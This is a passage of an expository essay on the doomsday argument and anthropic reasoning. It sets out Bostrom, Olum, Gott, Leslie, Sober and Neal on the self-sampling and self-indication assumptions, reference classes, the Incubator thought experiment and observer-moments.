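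Olum argues that this difference should not matter. In his main example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, you give heads an even chance before learning this and are 99% confident of heads afterward. Under SIA, you start out 99% confident of tails, because tails creates far more people, and after learning your room number, you give heads and tails equal chances.

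Olum compares two experiments in which a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to fill ten rooms or a thousand. If she picks all the subjects at random from a large pool, you are much more likely to take part when she needs a thousand, so the SIA answer is correct. If she guarantees you a place either way, the SSA answer is correct. Olum thinks that God's coin toss resembles the random experiment because everyone in it can reason the same way, whereas in the other experiment only you have a guaranteed place.

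Bostrom rejects SIA because you could never have discovered that you did not exist. He argues that you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, and were never at risk of being left out. He also points out that SIA would make us certain that the universe is infinite if we gave that any prior probability and the alternative was a finite number of observers.

Bostrom's best-known objection to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the Presumptuous Philosopher. He imagines that in 2100, physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally likely. On the first theory, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the second, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second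 theory a trillion times more likely.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally likely beforehand. But he suggests that theories of very large universes might need a lower prior probability, reduced in proportion to the universe's size. Similarly, if a stranger offers you ten million dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, although you might have believed a smaller promise from the same stranger.

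In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, but have no such preference for universes with less in them. They then change the example so that the two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers populate it. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against the physicists' one thousand that the experiment will favour the more populous theory, and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but he started with odds of a trillion to one in favour of that theory. He still favours it by about a million to one, so he gladly bets again.

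Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agrees that the philosopher is being unreasonable but denies that SIA is to blame. He thinks a doomsday argument can start from any fact that is true of exactly one person however many people there are, such as being alone at a certain address at a certain minute. The philosopher could use such a fact to cancel the effect of SIA. Bostrom objects, in the *Anthropic Preprint Archive* on his website, that everybody comes from some planet or region, so everybody would have a reason to favour the less populous theory, whatever their evidence. This seems right, since a discovery cannot be evidence for a theory if every possible result would have favoured that theory. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, also defends Bostrom against Monton.

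Bostrom has fewer objections to Gott because he rejects SIA. The selection effect is a strong objection to Gott's forecasts for the Wall and Stonehenge, because a visitor could have come when they were not standing. It would apply to the human species only if we knew about other civilisations or counted observers who might have existed, and Bostrom accepts neither. His case against Gott's forecast for humanity therefore depends mainly on the objection that Gott neglects the prior. Olum can go further because he accepts SIA. He thinks we should simply estimate the dangers we face, and he expects either an early disaster or, if we avoid one, a very long future in the galaxy.

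### Sober's tests

Sober thinks Gott and Leslie both make empirical claims about sampling, and that the evidence is against them. Gott's rule implies that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years will last more than another 1,950, which Sober finds very hard to believe. It also implies that older species will tend to outlast younger ones. Sober cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who argued in 1973 that the risk of extinction for a genus or family does not depend on its age.

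Van Valen's evidence is a problem for Gott's formula, but the moment of observation could still be random. The radioactive nucleus also has a constant risk of decaying, and we can still come across it at a random moment. The formula goes wrong in such cases because of the prior and the selection effect.

Sober challenges Leslie's sampling assumption by proposing a test with organisations that began at the same time and still exist. He argues that if the assumption were correct, the organisations he joined earliest should tend to close earliest. He joined a coin collectors' association as a child and a philosophers' association as an adult, and he sees no reason to expect the coin collectors' association to close first.

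This test doesn't work, because random sampling also predicts no correlation among the surviving organisations. Suppose Sober's date of joining really was random within each organisation's whole lifetime. Since he has already joined them all, the date is equally likely to be any past date, whether the organisation will close next year or in a century.

Sober says that if you have no data, "you should go out and get some" instead of using Gott's rule. Monton and Kierland answer that we may need a prediction before the data arrive. They add that, on Sober's view, the visitor to their geyser park should be equally unsurprised to see either geyser stop. They concede that this attitude is not irrational but find it hard to maintain in practice.

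A footnote in Sober's paper contains a better test of random sampling. By the start of 2002, 38 of Gott's 44 plays and musicals had closed, and a referee worked out how far through its run each had been when Gott noted its age in 1993. Twenty were in the first half of their runs and 18 in the second, spread fairly evenly throughout. Sober suggests that Broadway shows may therefore be an exception, with older ones likely to last longer. But Caves's analysis implies that we should expect the same even spread on a random date whether or not a show's age helps to predict when it will close.

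## The reference class, and why Bostrom accepts neither version

Gott could test his rule on Broadway because everyone agrees on which shows were running. It is harder to say which beings we should regard ourselves as a random sample of. Gott refers to all intelligent observers in his principle but only to humans in his forecast. This suggests that he needed a reference class and never settled on one, although Bostrom does not put the point this way.

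The choice of reference class often makes no difference. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* returns to the dungeon with 90 blue cells and 10 red ones, and puts polar bears in 10 of the blue cells. You know you are not a bear, so you could be in any of the other 90 cells, 80 of which are blue. The probability that your cell is blue is 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers. The choice matters when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as in the doomsday argument.

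Bostrom's simplest case of this kind is *Incubator*. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one room with a black-bearded man in it. If it lands heads, the machine makes a second room as well, and the man in that one has a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and everyone knows the set-up. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails?

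It is tempting to say 50%, because the coin is fair. But if you were 50% confident in the dark, you cannot stay at 50% now. A white beard would have proved heads, so a black beard must be evidence for tails. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) determines how strong that evidence is. A black beard is certain on tails and has a probability of 1/2 on heads, so

P(tails, given a black beard) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

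This is a small version of the doomsday argument. The black-bearded man corresponds to the people who exist however long humanity lasts, and the white-bearded man to those who exist only if it lasts a long time.

Now suppose that on heads the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a man. The probability of tails then stays at 1/2, because a rock can't wonder which room it is in, so you could not have found yourself to be one. Your confidence about the coin therefore depends on what the second room would have contained, even though you know you are in the first.

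Many beings fall between the man and the rock. Bostrom leaves open whether the class includes gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people with severe brain damage, people who cannot follow the reasoning behind SSA, and people who could follow it but have never thought about it. He also lists angels, superintelligent computers and posthumans, although he suspects no being can be too intelligent to belong. Posthumans and computers matter most for the doomsday argument because they might make up most of the population of a long future.

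### Choosing the class to suit the question

Leslie thought little depended on the choice of reference class. In a 1996 passage quoted in *The Doomsday Argument*, he says the argument gives an important warning even about the next few centuries. He expected those centuries to be heavily populated if no disaster came, and thought people were unlikely by then to be transferring human thought to machines and calling the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many thinkers in the field expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. He added that difficulty in finding the right class might be a sign that something was wrong with the argument itself.

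Leslie also proposed that we can choose where to draw the line around "human", which Bostrom explains with an urn of coloured balls. If you want to know how many of the balls are red, "red" is vague, but you can decide where red ends and pink begins, check which side of the line your ball falls on, and then calculate as usual. Leslie thinks that someone who wants to count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence may likewise do so, and someone interested only in people like us may leave them out.

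Bostrom tests this on a person with haemophilia who wants to know how many haemophiliacs there will ever be. It seems reasonable for them to estimate the number from their position among all haemophiliacs, but only if we assume haemophiliacs will remain a steady fraction of the population. Suppose instead that gene therapy might eliminate the condition long before our species dies out. Leslie's proposal would give haemophiliacs a special reason to expect the therapy to succeed, because success would make their own position less unusually early, but Bostrom thinks they have no such reason.

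His next, stranger example is the class of people born either on the same day as you or after 2002. At the end of 2002, this class contained only one day's births, including yours. If births continued at the same daily rate, Gott's formula would give at least a 97.5% chance that the last human birth would come within 39 days, by about 8 February 2003.

Leslie replies that we can prevent such results by adjusting the prior. Someone born with full knowledge of history would have thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would end in the week of their birth, and a low enough prior keeps the posterior low.

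Bostrom answers with a case in which the prior cannot do this. Suppose you are convinced that humans and people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same time. On ordinary evidence, you think there is a 25% chance that this will happen before 2100. You could regard yourself as a random human or as a random person who knows about Crick and Watson.

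Some invented totals show how much the answers can differ. If the end comes before 2100, 70 billion people will have lived, and 2 billion of them will have known about Crick and Watson. If it comes later, 700 billion will have lived, and 200 billion will have known. If the reference class is all humans, the larger total is ten times the smaller one, and the probability of an early end rises from 25% to 77%. If the class is only those who know about Crick and Watson, the ratio is a hundred and the probability rises to 97%. Both calculations start from the same prior for the same event, so at least one of the answers must be wrong. You could change the 25% to make the second answer 77%, but the new number would not be your estimate of the risk.

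Following the urn analogy more closely reconciles the two answers. If you draw a red ball from an urn of many colours, that is evidence that red balls are common in it. Similarly, if you are a random human, your knowing about Crick and Watson is evidence for a future in which many people know about them. In the example, one human in 35 knows if the end comes early, and ten in 35 know if it comes late. This makes the odds of an early end ten times lower, which brings its probability from 97% back to 77%. But this reasoning uses all humans as the reference class, so it gives up the free choice that Leslie offered.

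Simpson (2016), a later defender of the doomsday argument, again argues in *Apocalypse Now?* that having several reference classes does no harm. He was born at about 56 degrees north, and he considers how many people were born further south than he was in the world, in Europe, in Scotland or in a particular hospital. Each number gives a reasonable estimate of how many people in the same group were born further north. He warns only against choosing a landmark because it is close, as someone would by counting only births since the invention of nuclear weapons. That warning would rule out the birthday example, and probably the DNA one.

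But Simpson's groups end at different latitudes, so their estimates do not conflict. Conflicts arise when two groups end together, even if nobody chose either group because of a recent landmark. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), one person can do overlapping doomsday analyses for *Homo sapiens* and for the genus *Homo*. Gott based his interval of 5,100 years to 7.8 million years on a species 200,000 years old. If he had used the genus and taken it to be two million years old, both limits would have been ten times higher. If we are the last species of our genus, the two intervals are different forecasts of the same extinction.

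### What Leslie's version still lacks

*The Doomsday Argument* finds that even if everyone agreed on a reference class, the case for giving every birth rank the same probability would still have a gap. Bostrom explains the gap with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. A coin toss decides which urn a man draws from, and he draws number 7. He should now be 99.999% confident that his urn holds ten balls, but he insists that the chances are still even. We can ask him what probability he would have given to drawing number 7 if he had known beforehand that the urn held ten balls. If he says one in ten, he has accepted the probability used in the calculation.

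To persuade a sceptic about birth ranks in this way, we would have to describe a situation in which the sceptic knows everything relevant to human survival except their birth rank. Giving every rank the same probability would have to seem reasonable in that situation, and learning the rank would have to bring the sceptic back to exactly what they know now. Bostrom has not found such a situation. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the risk of nuclear war but has no idea when in human history they live.

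Bostrom argues that uncertainty about other intelligent species doesn't give you the ignorance of your rank that the argument needs. Suppose scientists discover that we are either the only intelligent species or one of a million similar species. If there are a million, you don't know your rank among all observers. Later evidence might show that we are alone, and you would then learn that your rank is about 60 billion. But you knew throughout that you were about the 60 billionth *human*. A sceptic can therefore be undecided about where humanity comes in the order of species while refusing to spread probability evenly over positions within humanity, so the argument doesn't lead them to raise the probability of early extinction.

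People can accept the calculation without concluding that humanity will probably die out soon, even if they don't start from a low prior or expect the population to shrink. They may believe there will be infinitely many humans, in which case everyone is infinitely early and the argument's meaning is unclear. Or they may expect our descendants to become posthumans in a different reference class. The argument would then show only that this change will probably happen before vastly more humans have lived. Similarly, Gott's one-in-a-billion chance of colonising the galaxy would apply only to colonists in our own class.

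### Sampling moments instead of people

Bostrom's final theory changes what we sample. He had found that SSA has strange results if the reference class includes all intelligent observers who ever exist. In one of his examples, Adam and Eve know that if Eve becomes pregnant, they will be the first two of billions of people. Under SSA, being that early is so unlikely that they can be almost certain she will not conceive.

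In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom divides each observer's life into brief segments called observer-moments. Under his Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, if the only observer who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, he should be two-thirds confident at any moment that he is in the first room. The answer is the same whether moments last five seconds or five minutes, as long as they are all the same length.

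Bostrom then returns to *Incubator* and supposes that the men spend one hour in the dark and one hour with the lights on. Each hour counts as one observer-moment per man. There are two moments on tails and four on heads, and in either case a man knows that his beard is black in exactly one of them. If all the moments belong to one class, the probability of being that moment is 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads. The black-bearded man is therefore two-thirds confident of tails, as before.

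But suppose the class depends on what the man knows at the time. Moments in the dark form one class, moments of knowing that one's beard is black form another, and moments of knowing that it is white form a third. Whichever way the coin landed, every moment in the black-bearded man's class is one of knowing that one's beard is black. His evidence therefore has probability 1 on both heads and tails, and his credence in heads stays at 50%.

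The man's change of classes when the lights come on needs a justification. In the dark, he would have said that tails had a probability of 2/3 if his beard turned out to be black, so it seems that he should adopt that figure when he sees that it is. Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it. He can no longer truthfully say "this is a moment at which I don't know my beard's colour", and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. Bostrom concludes that the man is free to change classes, but not that he has to.

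This freedom exposes the man to a sure loss. In the dark, he would pay 65p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed tails, with a refund if his beard is white, because he values the ticket at about 67p if his beard is black. Once he sees that his beard is black, he values it at 50p and would sell it for 52p. A bookmaker who knew no more about the coin than he did could make a guaranteed 13p from every black-bearded man. Bostrom would have to say that these trades are reasonable because the man's evidence has changed.

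The theory allows us to leave people of the distant future out of our reference class. Someone alive 10,000 years from now will already know that humanity survived the twenty-first century, just as the white-bearded man knows that the coin landed heads. If we leave out that person's moments, our early birth rank is no longer evidence for extinction.

Bostrom rejects the simplest definition of a reference class, which includes only moments that nobody could tell apart from the inside. This definition would prevent us from learning from observations in a very large universe, where somebody makes every possible observation. If your class contained only people with exactly your evidence, that evidence would have a probability of 1 under any theory that predicts at least one such person.

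He illustrates this with two equally likely theories about three rooms. According to the first, two rooms hold black-bearded people and one holds a white-bearded person. According to the second, the numbers are reversed. Seeing that your beard is black should make you two-thirds confident of the first theory. But if your reference class contains only black-bearded people, you stay at 50%.

So Bostrom puts people who know they have different beards in separate reference classes in *Incubator*, but needs to put them in the same class in this example. One difference is that everyone in the three rooms is still unsure which theory is true, whereas the white-bearded man in *Incubator* knows how the coin landed. Bostrom suggests that a class might consist of observers who follow the same rule to answer the same question. He admits that it is hard to tell when two people are following the same rule,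 and he expects the choice of class to remain partly subjective. He compares it to the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people can also disagree to some extent.

### Results that survive a change of class

If the choice of reference class is partly subjective, we need a way to tell which conclusions to trust. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* proposes that a conclusion is scientifically respectable if it holds for every class that a reasonable person might choose. Our confidence that our scientific measurements are not freak errors passes this test, because it requires a class only slightly wider than the people with exactly our evidence.

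Brandon Carter's attempt to estimate how many improbable steps human evolution required is nearly as robust to the choice of reference class. It uses the fact that we appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, well before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. The reasoning would fail if the class contained only observers who think that their planet is 4.5 billion years old, but there is no good reason to choose such a class.

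The doomsday argument requires us to put our present observer-moments in the same reference class as those of beings in the distant future, who may have different beliefs and concerns and may even think with different kinds of brains or computers. Bostrom calls this a very strong assumption and says we are under "no rational obligation" to make it. He describes the argument as "much shakier and hence non-compelling".

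Bostrom adds in a footnote that the argument gives better grounds for doubting that huge numbers of future people will be in states of mind much like ours than for doubting that humans will survive in large numbers in any form. Gott's forecast needs the wider reference class because it is about the survival of the species, whatever its members come to think about.

Bostrom therefore rejects Gott's version as wrong for any reference class, because it ignores the empirical prior, but he treats Leslie's as optional. Someone who chooses a very inclusive class and accepts the advice to Adam and Eve can consistently accept Leslie's conclusion too, and Bostrom says that Leslie himself is willing to do so. In the abstract of their reply to Olum, Bostrom and Ćirković likewise call the argument inconclusive and say that we can reject it without accepting the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).

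### Neal's objection

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal rejects the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth, while a choice of class reflects at most an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us. Neal thinks such a judgement should not affect our estimate of how likely humanity is to survive.

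He gives several examples of how the prediction depends on the choice of reference class. If our class included great apes only when they were intelligent enough, research into whether apes can learn language would alter our chances of colonising the galaxy. If our descendants colonised it only after implanting computers in their brains, those chances would depend on whether we regarded people with implants as human. We could also count intellectual communities instead of individuals. There were many in the past, but modern communications have joined them into one. If civilisation collapsed, there would be many again, whereas a civilisation that could colonise the galaxy would probably remain a single community. The same reasoning would then make colonisation *more* likely.

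This objection is strongest against Leslie, who needs a particular kind of reference class to reach his conclusion. Bostrom already does not trust conclusions that depend heavily on the choice of class. But he still allows two people who agree about every physical danger to disagree about the chance of extinction because they chose different classes. Neal finds that unreasonable.

Neal shows that the dependence on the reference class disappears if we combine SSA with SIA, because the size of the class then cancels out, provided the class includes everyone who might have your evidence. He prefers a method that needs neither assumption, which is to ask how probable each hypothesis makes it that *somebody* exists with all your memories. In *Incubator*, both heads and tails produce a black-bearded man, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Similarly, the number of people born later doesn't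 affect the probability that somebody exists with your memories and a birth rank of 60 billion, so the doomsday shift disappears.

The online post *Anthropics* points out that Neal's method can be inconsistent over time when there might be exact copies of you. Suppose there is either one of you or two, with equal probability, and each copy tosses a coin. The probability that somebody sees heads is 1/2 if there is one of you and 3/4 if there are two. On seeing heads, you become 60% confident that there are two. But you would reach the same figure on seeing tails, so you could have known beforehand that your confidence would rise. Neal limits his method to universes too small to be likely to contain two people with exactly the same memories.

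Neal says in a single sentence that Gott's version rests on "an unsupported intuition". *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* replies that it is unclear whether Neal's method also avoids Gott's conclusion. The answer depends on the prior. Under Neal's method, a birth rank rules out only totals smaller than itself. If we start with Gott's prior of 1/N, we are left with 1/N for the remaining totals. Those probabilities add up to infinity, so they give no forecast. Starting with 1/N² instead gives exactly Gott's figures, but they come from the prior and not from any assumption that we are typical.
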